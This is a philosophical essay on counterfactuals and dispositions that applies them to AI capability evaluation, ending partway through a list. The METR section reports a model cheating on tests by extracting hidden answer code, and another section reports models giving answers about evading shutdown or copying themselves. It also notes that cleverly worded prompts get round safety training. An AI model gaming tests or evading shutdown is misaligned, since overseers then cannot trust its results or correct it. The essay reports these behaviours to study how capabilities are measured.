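Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) published versions of the best-known account, which addresses a problem that Goodman had raised. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary kitchen, although striking alone doesn't guarantee a flame. The speaker also assumes other facts, such as the oxygen in the room, but can't assume every fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Keeping just those facts that would still hold if someone struck the match explains one counterfactual by means of others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out.

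Stalnaker and Lewis explain counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The more a world resembles ours, the closer it is. "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the closest worlds where A does. In the closest worlds where someone strikes the match, the kitchen has oxygen, so the match lights. The closest worlds where someone strikes it in a room without oxygen are further away, and in those it stays unlit.

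Lewis counts "if A were so, C would be so" as true exactly when A is impossible or some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. Stalnaker instead counts it as true when C holds in the single closest world where A holds.

The British philosopher Kit Fine soon found a problem with "more like ours". Suppose that President Nixon had a button for launching nuclear missiles and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a lucky short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. In 1979 Lewis replied with a ranking of what counts towards closeness, most important first:

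1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Match actual history exactly over as large a stretch of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of the laws.
4. Approximate resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

A world with the short circuit would need an extra small violation of the laws and would resemble our peaceful world only approximately, so the short circuit does not make it closer to ours.

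This ranking gives the expected answer that the rubber band would have snapped if somebody had pulled it. In the closest worlds where somebody pulls it, its molecules are as they actually were and the same laws apply afterwards. Lewis could say this while holding that laws are just part of the best summary of what actually happens. On his view, what actually happens and the ranking together make the claim about the band true.

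A conventionalist will point out that Lewis designed the ranking to fit what people say about cases like Nixon's. It doesn't fit everything they say. In Sidney Morgenbesser's example, you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It is natural to say that you would have won if you had bet, which assumes that the coin would still have landed heads, even though the toss came after your decision. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. So we have some choice about what "would" means, as we do about which falls count towards fragility, but this only lets us choose which question to ask, not how it is answered.

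### Caesar's weapons and Verdi's nationality

The American logician W. V. Quine gave two famous examples of how hard it can be to say which worlds are closest. One is about what Julius Caesar would have done if he had been in charge during the Korean War. "He would have used the atom bomb" sounds right in a conversation about his brutality, but "he would have used catapults" may sound better in one about his choice of weapons. Both speakers can be right, because they hold different facts about Caesar fixed. The apparent conflict disappears once they say whether their Caesar has learned about modern weapons.

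The other example is harder to deal with. Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, gives Quine's pair as follows:

- If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian.
- If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French.

A world where both composers are Italian seems as close to ours as one where both are French, and both worlds seem closer than one where the composers are Sri Lankan. Nothing in the conversation usually breaks the tie. In a passage that Rieger quotes, Quine wondered whether examples like this allow any coherent theory of counterfactuals.

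Lewis allows several worlds to tie as closest and concludes that both sentences are false, since each fails in some of those worlds. Stalnaker's theory requires a single closest world, which he admits is an idealisation. He treats "closest" as vague here. On one way of making it precise the first sentence is true, and on another the second is true, so neither is definitely true or definitely false. But Stalnaker counts a statement as true if it holds on every way of making "closest" precise. Bizet is either Italian or not Italian on each of them, so it is true that either he would have been Italian or he would not have been.

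| Claim about what would have been so if the two had been compatriots | Stalnaker | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Bizet would have been Italian | Indeterminate | False |
| Bizet would not have been Italian | Indeterminate | False |
| One or other of the two claims above is true | True | False |
| Both would have been Italian or both would have been French | True | True |

The claim in the third row is an instance of conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would be so if A were, or C would not be so if A were. Ordinary speech gives it some support. Even Lewis conceded, as *Talking about worlds* reports, that it sounds like a contradiction to deny both that Bizet would be Italian and that he would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* also gives an argument from probability, using a fair coin that nobody ever flips.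 Most people put the probability that it would have landed heads at 50 per cent, and the same for tails. The two claims can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true should be 100 per cent. On Lewis's view both claims are certainly false, so people should give each a probability of 0.

Lewis can argue from the word "might" that neither "would" claim is true. Suppose Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. It seems true that Bizet might have been Italian, and also true that he might not have been. Lewis takes the first to mean that it is false that Bizet would not have been Italian, and the second to mean that it is false that he would have been. Stalnaker replies that "he might have been Italian" usually means that, for all we know, he would have been.

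The evidence from speech seems weak either way. "I don't think it will rain" normally conveys that the speaker thinks it will stay dry, yet nobody infers that people have an opinion about the weather on every day of the year. Shaffer suggests a way to explain the example without settling the logic. We can't choose between Quine's two sentences because believing that Bizet and Verdi were both Italian would disturb the rest of our beliefs about as much as believing that both were French. Believing that both were Dutch would disturb them more.

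Stalnaker and Lewis agree that nothing about the world favours an Italian Bizet over a French Verdi. For untested behaviour, this agreement matters more than their disagreement about ties. Lewis counts tied counterfactuals as false, so he can still say that every counterfactual is true or false, whereas Stalnaker has to make an exception for them. A realist about the diamond can accept either view, because no stone behaves like wax under the knife in the closest worlds, and so there is no tie about the diamond.

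### Whether Jones was brave

In his 1959 paper "Truth", the philosopher Michael Dummett considered a man called Jones, now dead, who never faced danger. Dummett assumed that "Jones was brave" means that Jones would have acted bravely if he had faced danger. We may know everything about Jones's life that people ordinarily count as evidence of courage and still have no reason to say either that he would have acted bravely or that he would not.

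Many people want to insist that Jones was either brave or not. They rely on bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, which Rumfitt says in *Bivalence and Determinacy* has been disputed for centuries. Realists conclude that something must have made one answer right, perhaps a trait of character or a state of Jones's nervous system that nobody could have discovered from how he lived. Dummett thought this reasoning was backwards. We learned to use the word "brave" by learning which facts justify calling someone brave, and he held that if the statement about Jones is true, it must be true because of a fact of that sort. On his view, if no amount of looking would turn up such a fact, we have no right to assume that the statement is true or false.

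Jones is a more difficult case than the diamond. A jeweller can learn about one diamond from others, but we can learn little about a man's courage from his neighbour's record as a soldier. We also don't know of any structure in people that underlies courage as the crystal lattice underlies hardness. If scientists found a feature of the brain that reliably distinguished people who stand firm from people who run, and a scan of Jones showed it, Dummett could accept that as a good reason to call him brave. The realist goes further and says that the state of Jones's brain in 1959 already determined whether he was brave, before anyone knew what to look for.

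That is plausible if the same danger, met in the same way, would always have had the same effect on a man with exactly Jones's brain. But dangers include burning houses, enemy soldiers and angry dogs, and Jones might have faced a fire calmly and run from a dog. Perhaps bravery is better understood as acting bravely in enough of the dangers a person could meet, much as Manley and Wasserman understand fragility. Jones could then have been clearly brave, clearly a coward or somewhere in between. If he was in between, the question of whether he was brave has no sharp answer because "brave" is vague, and he could have been a borderline case even if he had fought in three wars.

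Timothy Williamson defends bivalence differently in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals* (1988). He distinguishes denying a whole conditional from denying its second part. "It is false that Jones would have acted bravely" does not imply "Jones would have acted otherwise", because in a tie both conditionals are false. So someone who finds no reason to accept either conditional has not found a statement that is neither true nor false. Williamson here sides with Lewis against Stalnaker, and his distinction removes one quick argument from the Jones case to the failure of bivalence. It doesn't fully answer Dummett, though. A lack of evidence either way doesn't show that the case is a tie, since Jones may have had a steady courage that he never displayed. If nobody could ever find out whether he had that courage, Dummett can ask what makes it true or false that the case is a tie.

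Peirce's defence of bivalence is less ambitious. Legg and Misak explain that he treated it as an assumption that inquirers have to make to carry on inquiring. He said that people adopt it by a "saltus", a leap without justification, and that without such assumptions we would "be quite unable to know anything of positive fact". For example, a biographer who decided in advance that there was no truth about Jones's courage would have no reason to read his letters.

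By 1902 Peirce no longer claimed that every intelligible question must have a discoverable true answer. He described this as a view he had held when "my bottle was filled from the udders of Kant". On his later view, someone can look for the truth about Jones, as Peirce recommends, and still allow that there may be nothing to find. This fits his belief that "it would be X" and "it would be not-X" can both be false. That belief conflicts with conditional excluded middle but not with bivalence, since a false claim still has a truth value.

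### Chance, and whether most counterfactuals are false

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thought we would not say either was right unless some further fact decided it. Hájek thinks both are wrong because, if the toss is really a matter of chance, nothing determines how it would have landed.

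Hájek then extends this to nearly everything we say with "would":

1. If C has some chance of not happening when A happens, then if A happened, C might not happen.
2. If C might not happen, then it is false that C *would* happen.
3. According to quantum mechanics, ordinary events nearly always have some tiny chance of going differently. A person who jumps has a minute chance of not coming down.
4. So "if I jumped, I would come down" is false, and so are most of the counterfactuals that people ever utter.

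One reply is that the person would come down because the alternative is extremely improbable. Hannes Leitgeb has developed a theory on which a sufficiently high chance does make a counterfactual true. Hájek objects with a coin that has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. If that chance is high enough to make "it would land heads" true, then in a series of 100 million tosses, toss 1 would land heads, toss 2 would land heads, and so on to the last. Together, these imply that every toss would land heads. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same standard it would *not* happen. Raising the standard doesn't help, since there is always a longer series of tosses.

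To escape this, the defender of high chances must deny that "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" together imply "if A, then both B and C". This principle, called agglomeration, is very hard to give up if "would" describes what happens in the closest worlds. It is easier to give up in practice, since a builder may trust each of ten thousand bricks not to crack and still order spares, and we don't usually accuse her of contradicting herself. But she would probably express her attitude better by saying that each brick would *almost certainly* hold, which Hájek can accept.

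Lewis tried to exclude the bizarre outcomes in another way. He called an event a quasi-miracle if it breaks no law but its chance outcomes form a remarkable pattern, as if coordinated. He treated worlds with quasi-miracles as further from ours, so they don't count when we ask what would happen if someone jumped. J. R. G. Williams proposed a more exact version, which excludes outcomes that are not *typical*. A hundred heads in a row is as probable as any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses, but it is not typical of a fair coin.

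Hájek has two good objections. First, whether an outcome is remarkable seems to depend on people, while chances are part of physics. Second, if no remarkable outcome would ever happen in any experiment, then no run of a hundred fair coin tosses would be all heads, even if someone repeated the run for longer than the universe has existed. Yet in a long enough series, the absence of any remarkable outcome would itself be remarkable. Williams's version also makes it true by the meaning of "would" that many tosses of a coin would give a typical sequence, when they might not.

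Other philosophers reject the step from "might not" to "it is false that it would", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their proposals. Karen Lewis argues that the far-fetched possibilities are irrelevant in most conversations, so "I would come down" is true there. Orri Stefánsson holds that "I might not come down" shows only that we can't know that I would. He supposes that some facts about what would have happened do not depend on anything more fundamental. Hájek rejects facts of this kind in *Contra counterfactism*. Such facts would settle even the question about the stolen coin, but it is difficult to see what could make one answer correct rather than the other.

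Hájek says that most ordinary counterfactuals are false but perfectly good to assert. He thinks they would be mostly false even in a world without chance. For example, "If I were in my office, I would be breathing normally" doesn't specify where every air molecule would be, and a few of the possible arrangements would send all the air into one corner.

If he is right, the jeweller should say that corundum would almost certainly have failed to scratch the diamond. That is a much smaller concession than Peirce made in 1878. It replaces a claim about what would have happened with a claim about its chance, and someone who gave the untested diamond a high chance of yielding to a fingernail would still be wrong. The would-be that Peirce found in a die was likewise a tendency towards a certain ratio and did not settle any single throw. (A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random may have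 tendencies of this kind.)

### When unperformed measurements have consequences

No experiment could decide between Stalnaker and Lewis on Bizet's nationality or show how the stolen coin would have landed. But in quantum physics, assumptions about tests nobody carries out can affect what we should expect from the tests people do carry out. The Northern Irish physicist John Bell found the first example of this in 1964, and John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published the version physicists call CHSH, after their initials, in 1969.

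A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who work in distant laboratories. Alice can make either of two measurements on her particle, and Bob can make either of two on his. Every measurement gives +1 or −1. Alice and Bob each make only one measurement per pair of particles, so two of the four possible measurements are not made on any given pair.

Suppose that all four have definite results anyway. Call Alice's results A and A′, and Bob's B and B′. Suppose also that Alice's result for a given measurement does not depend on what Bob chooses to measure, or Bob's on what Alice chooses. Then for each pair of particles there is a definite number

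> S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are each +1 or −1. If they are equal, B − B′ is 0 and B + B′ is 2 or −2. If they differ, B + B′ is 0 and B − B′ is 2 or −2. Either way one bracket is 0, and multiplying the other by +1 or −1 gives S a value of 2 or −2. The average of S over many pairs must therefore lie between −2 and 2.

Alice and Bob can't observe S for any one pair, because they learn only one of the four products. But they can average AB over the pairs on which they measured A and B, do the same for the other three products, and combine the averages. This gives a fair estimate of the average of S if their choices of what to measure are independent of the results the particles would give. Peirce required the same of anyone who samples diamonds to learn whether diamonds are hard.

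Quantum mechanics predicts that suitably prepared particles will exceed the limit. With the best choice of measurements, the first three averages are each about 0.707 and the last is about −0.707, which gives 2√2, or about 2.83.

Bas Hensen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested this in 2015 with electrons in two laboratories 1.3 kilometres apart. In 245 trials they found a value of 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Their experiment closed two loopholes that had weakened earlier ones. The laboratories were too far apart for a signal travelling at the speed of light to carry information about the choice made in one to the other before the measurement there was over. They also recorded a result in every trial, so they did not have to assume that the detected particles were representative of missed ones. The statistical evidence was modest, since an account that respects the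 limit could produce data at least this extreme with a probability of up to about 4 per cent. Two experiments with photons in the same year gave much stronger evidence.

So at least one of the assumptions behind the limit is false. The most important are these:

- *Definite results.* Each measurement has a result that it would give, whether or not anyone performs it.
- *Locality.* What happens in one laboratory does not depend on the choice made in the other.
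- *Independence.* The choices of what to measure have no connection with the states of the particles.

Unperformed measurements could still have definite results. In the physicist David Bohm's theory, the full state of the particles and the equipment determines every result, including those of measurements nobody makes. The theory agrees with the quantum predictions because it gives up locality. Giving up definite results doesn't by itself remove the limit of 2. The limit still holds if each particle has only a chance of giving +1 and, once we know the complete state of the pair, neither the choice nor the result on one side makes any difference to the chances on the other. Someone who rejects definite results must therefore also accept that distant results can be connected in a way that no local chances of this kind explain.

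None of this makes the hardness of the burned diamond indefinite. The argument against Alice and Bob's four definite results depends on correlations too strong for any assignment of results that satisfies locality and independence. Scratch tests on diamonds don't produce such correlations. We can suppose, without contradicting any observation, that every diamond would have resisted every piece of corundum that never reached it.

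Even for particles, quantum mechanics predicts a good deal about measurements nobody makes. If a physicist has just measured an electron's spin in one direction and found +1, repeating the measurement immediately would give +1 again, provided nothing disturbed the electron. Where the theory doesn't predict a single result, it still gives each possible result a definite chance. The electrons in Delft were held in place by the lattices of two small diamonds, and the same theory predicts that a piece of corundum would have almost no chance of scratching such a lattice, a prediction that holds whether or not anyone tests it.

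## What it means to say that an AI model can do something

The claim that a piece of corundum would fail to scratch a diamond includes the test, whereas the claim that an AI model can write malware leaves out who asks, in what words and with what tools. No one can decide whether such a claim states a fact without knowing which conditional, if any, it stands for, such as "if a user asked in these words, the model would write malware".

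### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin's answer is the conditional analysis of model abilities. They reach it by repairing a crude test, in which a model counts as able to do X if it succeeds at one task of kind X.

A single success does little to show that a model can do something. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of its output at random. It could produce the right answer to any sum once, but nobody would say that it can add. To count as able to do something, a model therefore has to succeed reliably over a range of suitable questions. They don't fix a percentage, because the right threshold depends on the ability. For hate speech, it may be enough to worry about if the model produces it in a single situation.

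One failure is also weak evidence that a model can't do something. A man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may get them wrong in bad light. A language model's performance similarly depends on what Harding and Sharadin call background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the procedure that picks each next word from the model's scores. A natural proposal is that a model can do X if it reliably does X in *some* background conditions, and they think most AI researchers already use "can" in roughly this way.

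The proposal lets in too much. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. A user who supplied the right number with every sum would make almost any obedient model "add" reliably. A model that has memorised the answers to a test raises the same problem, and both cases resemble mimics, which produce the behaviour without the disposition. To exclude them, Harding and Sharadin add a condition:

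> A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which, across suitable questions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model aims at X.

They call the "if" part "trying", but they don't mean that the model has a will or an intention. Their test for trying is that the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

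If the tester replaces 23 with 24, the answer from a model that is adding should rise by one, from 57 to 58. If the tester rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", the model should give the same answer as before, 57. The model instructed to answer 57 fails the first part, and a model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 will probably fail the second. Trying to add doesn't require getting the sum right, so a model whose totals were always one too low would pass both parts.

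Researchers already run tests like this. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that scored well on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When the researchers wrote examples in which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

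To evaluate a model on this account, testers do the following:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many questions.
2. Put the questions to the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard every output that fails a test for trying, which they must choose in advance.
4. Look for a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain.

If step 3 removes nearly everything, the verdict rests on very little, as Harding and Sharadin warn.

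They also admit that their test for trying has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has nothing irrelevant to vary. The test also cannot separate two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour. For these cases they suggest examining what happens inside the model. Because the test depends on how the model would have answered other questions, their analysis of "can" puts one conditional inside another.

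### Prompts, training and fair comparisons

Harding and Sharadin treat an ability as something that underlies a model's performance and stays the same when the methods of eliciting it change. This lets them distinguish prompts that get a model to try from prompts that help it succeed when it tries. Among other things, worked examples at the start of a prompt get the model to try by making clear which task the user has in mind. Asking the model to write out its reasoning helps it succeed.

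They apply the same distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's preferences between answers. This training makes a model much less likely to try to produce hate speech. But cleverly worded prompts can get round it, and a little more training undoes it, so they conclude that the model usually keeps the ability. A perfect filter on the model's output would also mask the ability without removing it, although the model and filter together would lack it.

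Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so on Harding and Sharadin's view it creates a second model. If the second model succeeds at a task, that is only indirect evidence about the first, and the evidence is better when the fine-tuning was slight. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computing the fine-tuning needs.

Harding and Sharadin's account also implies that giving two models identical prompts may be unfair, like examining two historians in English when only one of them speaks it fluently. They would have testers find the conditions in which each model does best. To rule out prompts that give the answer away, testers would use the account's test of whether a model is trying.

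### A model that is unable to try

In the 1960s Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised what became the standard objection to analyses of this kind. Someone terrified of spiders might be unable to pick one up because she can't bring herself to try, even though she would succeed if she tried.

Harding and Sharadin describe an equivalent case for a model, so far hypothetical, in which training has worked so well that no prompt, however devious, gets the model to try to produce hate speech. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, but "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true.

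Their procedure does not help here, because step 3 would discard every output. If the conditional in their definition is material, it is true merely because the model never tries. The model then "can" produce hate speech only in the sense that Carnap's burned match was "soluble" because it was never put in water. If the conditional is counterfactual, they need to specify what would make the model try. By hypothesis, a different prompt would not. Different parameters might, but on their view that would be a different model. They doubt in a footnote that the conditional has a determinate truth value, and the doubt seems justified.

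Harding and Sharadin can reply with an amendment they borrow from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. On this version, an agent can do X if some action is practically available to her and trying to do that action would result in her doing X. This allows that a nervous dancer who flails about whenever she tries to dance can still dance, because she would dance well if she just tried to follow the drum. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. The perfectly trained model would almost never produce such an output, so on this measure it lacks the ability.

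This gives the verdict they wanted, but somebody must choose a probability threshold, because language models typically assign at least a tiny probability to every possible text. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with what they say about fine-tuning. If a few minutes of further training brought the hate speech back, that would be evidence that the model had the ability all along, but the amended analysis implies that the model had lost it.

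A company that plans to publish a model's parameters needs to know how a few minutes of training would change the model, because anyone could then train it. A company that only lets customers type prompts has less reason to care. The two companies might mean different things when they say the model "can" do something, without disagreeing about how it would respond to any prompt or any training.

### Ability as a quantity behind the scores

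*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* doesn't mention trying in its definition of capability. It treats a capability as a latent quantity, one that nobody observes directly and that testers infer from a pattern of successes and failures. The mathematics comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. Each question has a difficulty b, each test taker has an ability θ, and the probability of success is

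> P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The number a determines how sharply the chance of success falls as questions get harder. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 2 has about a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 1 and about 12 per cent on one of difficulty 4.

Psychologists usually work out a question's difficulty from how a population of test takers did on it. The paper builds on a newer method, in which a language model rates each question against a written scale. The rating doesn't depend on who else took the test, so testers can rate a new question before anyone has answered it. The formula gives a definite chance of success on that question, so it is a theory of untested behaviour as well as a way of scoring tests.

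Propensities need a different formula, because each task has a range of suitable levels of the propensity. Suppose a model that likes red has to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can like red much more and still choose correctly. The paper therefore multiplies two curves of the kind above, one for each end of the range. Removing the upper limit gives back the formula for capability.

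To measure propensities separately, the researchers wrote easy questions, so that lack of skill would seldom explain a wrong answer. The propensities they estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and predictions improved when they combined propensities with capabilities. This is some evidence that the estimates reflect something about the models and not just the questions. A conventionalist could still call θ a convenient summary of results, but would then struggle, as Peirce did in 1878, to explain why the summary keeps predicting new cases.

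The scale for θ, though, is partly a matter of choice. Write Θ for e^θ and B for e^b, and the formula becomes

> P = Θ^a / (Θ^a + B^a),

which gives exactly the same probabilities. If a model's ability rises from 1 to 2 to 3 on the first scale, it rises from about 2.7 to 7.4 to 20.1 on the second. The gains are equal on one scale and growing on the other, and no test result could show which scale is right. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader complaint, that AI capability has no "good y-axis", meaning a scale on which one more unit is always the same amount of improvement. This affects claims about how fast models are improving. It doesn't affect which of two models has the higher θ, or how likely either is to answer a given question.

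### Ability as whatever the protocol shows

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Such a protocol fully specifies a test, including the inputs, the tools, the number of attempts, any further training and the scoring rule. He prefers this definition because many incompatible explanations of what happens inside a model can fit the same outputs.

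His experiment shows why someone might want to limit claims about a model to the protocol used to test it. He used 76 scenarios that tempt a model to do things such as evade shutdown or copy itself, and added a short instruction to the end of each prompt. When the instruction stressed finishing the task without interruption, one version of the Qwen3 model gave worrying answers about 82 per cent of the time, as judged by a second model. When the instruction demanded openness and obedience to human overrides, the rate was under 3 per cent. It would be unhelpful to ask which of these is the model's true rate.

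But the word "can" in Hoscilowicz's definition has two readings. The first defines a capability by the test, as what a system *does* when somebody runs the protocol. A model on which nobody runs it then lacks the capability, or else the word doesn't apply to it, as with Carnap's match. The second defines a capability as what the system *would* do if somebody ran the protocol. This allows the capability to be a fact that the test reveals, but it relies on a counterfactual, as Harding and Sharadin's definition does, though a more precise one.

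Hoscilowicz doesn't keep to the first reading himself, since two of his remarks assume that a model's results reflect an underlying ability or tendency. He discusses removing a model's "latent ability" to represent a hazard, such as making biological weapons, so that the behaviour becomes harder to elicit. He also warns against treating a difference of a few percentage points as strong evidence about "the underlying tendency".

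*Extended Intelligence* (2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. Because an agent's performance generally changes with its surroundings, the paper ascribes this disposition to the agent together with its context, which may include tools and other agents, rather than to the agent alone. A model with a search engine and the same model without one are therefore two systems with different dispositions. This account is compatible with realism, since it ascribes the disposition to a larger system without making it depend on how we speak. The account resembles the view that a city is vulnerable partly because of its neighbours.

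### One model with three time horizons

METR, a non-profit research institute, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI ability called the 50 per cent time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The method has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and the researchers time them.
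2. The model attempts the same tasks, and the researchers score each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. They find the length of task at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that the curve is logistic, so it has the same shape as the formula from item response theory. The time people need for a task represents the task's difficulty, and the crossing point represents the model's ability.

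In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it scored such attempts.

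| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of rule also affects how the model ranks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that figure under the first rule and far above it under the third.

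Scoring attempts that involve cheating as failures measures how long a task the model will complete without cheating, which depends on its propensity to cheat as well as its skill. Scoring them as successes measures how long a task it can get marked as correct by any means. That would be useful for judging how well the model breaks out of test environments, but it is little evidence of programming ability.

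Leaving out the cheating attempts comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure. An output that copies a hidden answer isn't aimed at solving the programming problem, so it should count as neither a success nor a failure. But their warning about discarding too much also applies, because without those attempts METR had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

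METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and choosing one rule, such as leaving the cheating out, would not be enough to produce one. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the curve at that length is based on few results. The interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

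METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This reasoning would be strange if the model's ability were simply its result on METR's own test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which also treats them as distinct from the measurements.

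### One model with two harnesses

The choice of equipment can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by playing. Humans can solve all of the games, and the scoring compares a model's efficiency with theirs.

A language model can't play these games alone. It needs a harness, a program that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it has available. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent with a plain harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 95 per cent with a harness that its maker designed to manage what the model can see.

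Someone who wants to compare models under identical conditions will use the lower figure. Harding and Sharadin's account favours the higher one, since it looks for the conditions in which each model does best. But the higher figure is the right one only if the model, and not the harness, plays the game. Keeping an orderly record of past moves is like providing good light for the man with the vases. If the harness also worked out the rules of the game, it would be doing part of the model's job. Harding and Sharadin accept that very complex equipment around a model may be better counted as part of a new model, in which case the higher score would belong to the model and equipment together.

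An optician may find that a woman can read the bottom line of a chart with her glasses and only the top line without them. A driving licence authority will want the first result, and someone planning for her losing her glasses in the sea will want the second. The optician decides whether she wears the glasses but not which letters she reads correctly. Testers likewise have no say in what a model scores once they have chosen the harness. A prediction that the imagined model would score 30 per cent with the plain harness would be wrong under any choice of language.

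A result can still be irrelevant to what people want to know. Witkin objects that METR's tasks, unlike much real work, all allow automatic scoring, involve no other agents and seldom require careful use of limited resources. METR's researchers acknowledged these differences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models can manage has grown much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Both think METR's protocol is a poor guide to what the models would do in ordinary work, an objection that doesn't require METR's figures to be arbitrary.

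## An AI model deleted before it was tested

GPT-5.6 Sol can be tested again if anyone doubts METR's figures. Suppose instead that a company trains a model called Heron and spends a week trying it on letters, summaries and sums. Nobody asks it to look for security flaws in software. The company then erases every copy of Heron to free disk space, so nobody can test it again. A year later, a regulator asks whether Heron could have found a certain flaw in a bank's payment program. If it could have, the company was careless to keep it on an ordinary office server.

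### Six verdicts on Heron

On Peirce's 1878 view, neither answer is false, because nobody ever tested the ability. That view also gives little basis for saying which answer arranges the facts better. Calling the burned diamond hard avoids an exception to the rule that diamonds are hard, but there is no established rule about models like Heron that either answer would break.

The later Peirce would say the regulator is asking about a real would-be, one that bears on whether the company's storage plan was wise. But he called the burned diamond hard because of what he knew about other diamonds. Without similar knowledge about models like Heron, he could say there may be a fact about how Heron would have behaved, but not what it is.

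Carnap would introduce "can find this flaw" with a reduction sentence that applies only to models someone has set to look for the flaw, so neither the phrase nor its negation would apply to Heron. If researchers later found a law, for example that models trained in the same way on the same data either all find such a flaw or all miss it, he would extend the phrase to Heron by convention. Until then, he would leave the question open.

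Ryle would treat "Heron can find the flaw" as an inference ticket, a statement that permits us to infer that Heron will find the flaw if someone gives it the program. He would ask whether the week of trials gave good reason to accept that inference. Competent summaries are a poor reason, and corrections to faulty spreadsheets would have been a somewhat better one. He would not look for a hidden fact about Heron to make up for thin evidence.

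A structural realist would say that Heron's parameters, or weights, played the same role as the crystal lattice in a diamond. Heron had them all week. Together with the way computers work, they made it true or false that Heron would have found the flaw if someone had given it the program in a particular way, even if the regulator never learns which.

Dummett's anti-realist would ask what could justify either answer, and would refuse to assume that one of them is true if nothing could. A lot then depends on the company's records. If it kept the training data, the training program and a log of every random choice, its engineers might be able to repeat the training and get exactly the same parameters. If a clerk then shreds the log, the anti-realist loses a reason to think the question has an answer, even though Heron had already been deleted and the shredding did nothing to it. It is also hard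 to be sure that no evidence will ever turn up. As Peirce pointed out in 1878, hardly anyone a few years earlier would have expected people to learn what the stars are made of.

### A calculation that nobody performs

A realist can say more about Heron than about the diamond, because running a language model is a calculation. The computer turns the input into numbers and combines them with the parameters to score every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text, then repeats. If it picks at random, it normally uses random-looking numbers that depend only on a starting number, the seed. So the parameters, the input, the seed and the exact arithmetic together allow only one output.

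The claim that Heron would have produced a certain text therefore breaks up into three simpler claims:

- *History.* Heron had certain numbers as its parameters.
- *Mathematics.* A calculation with those numbers, that input and that seed gives that text.
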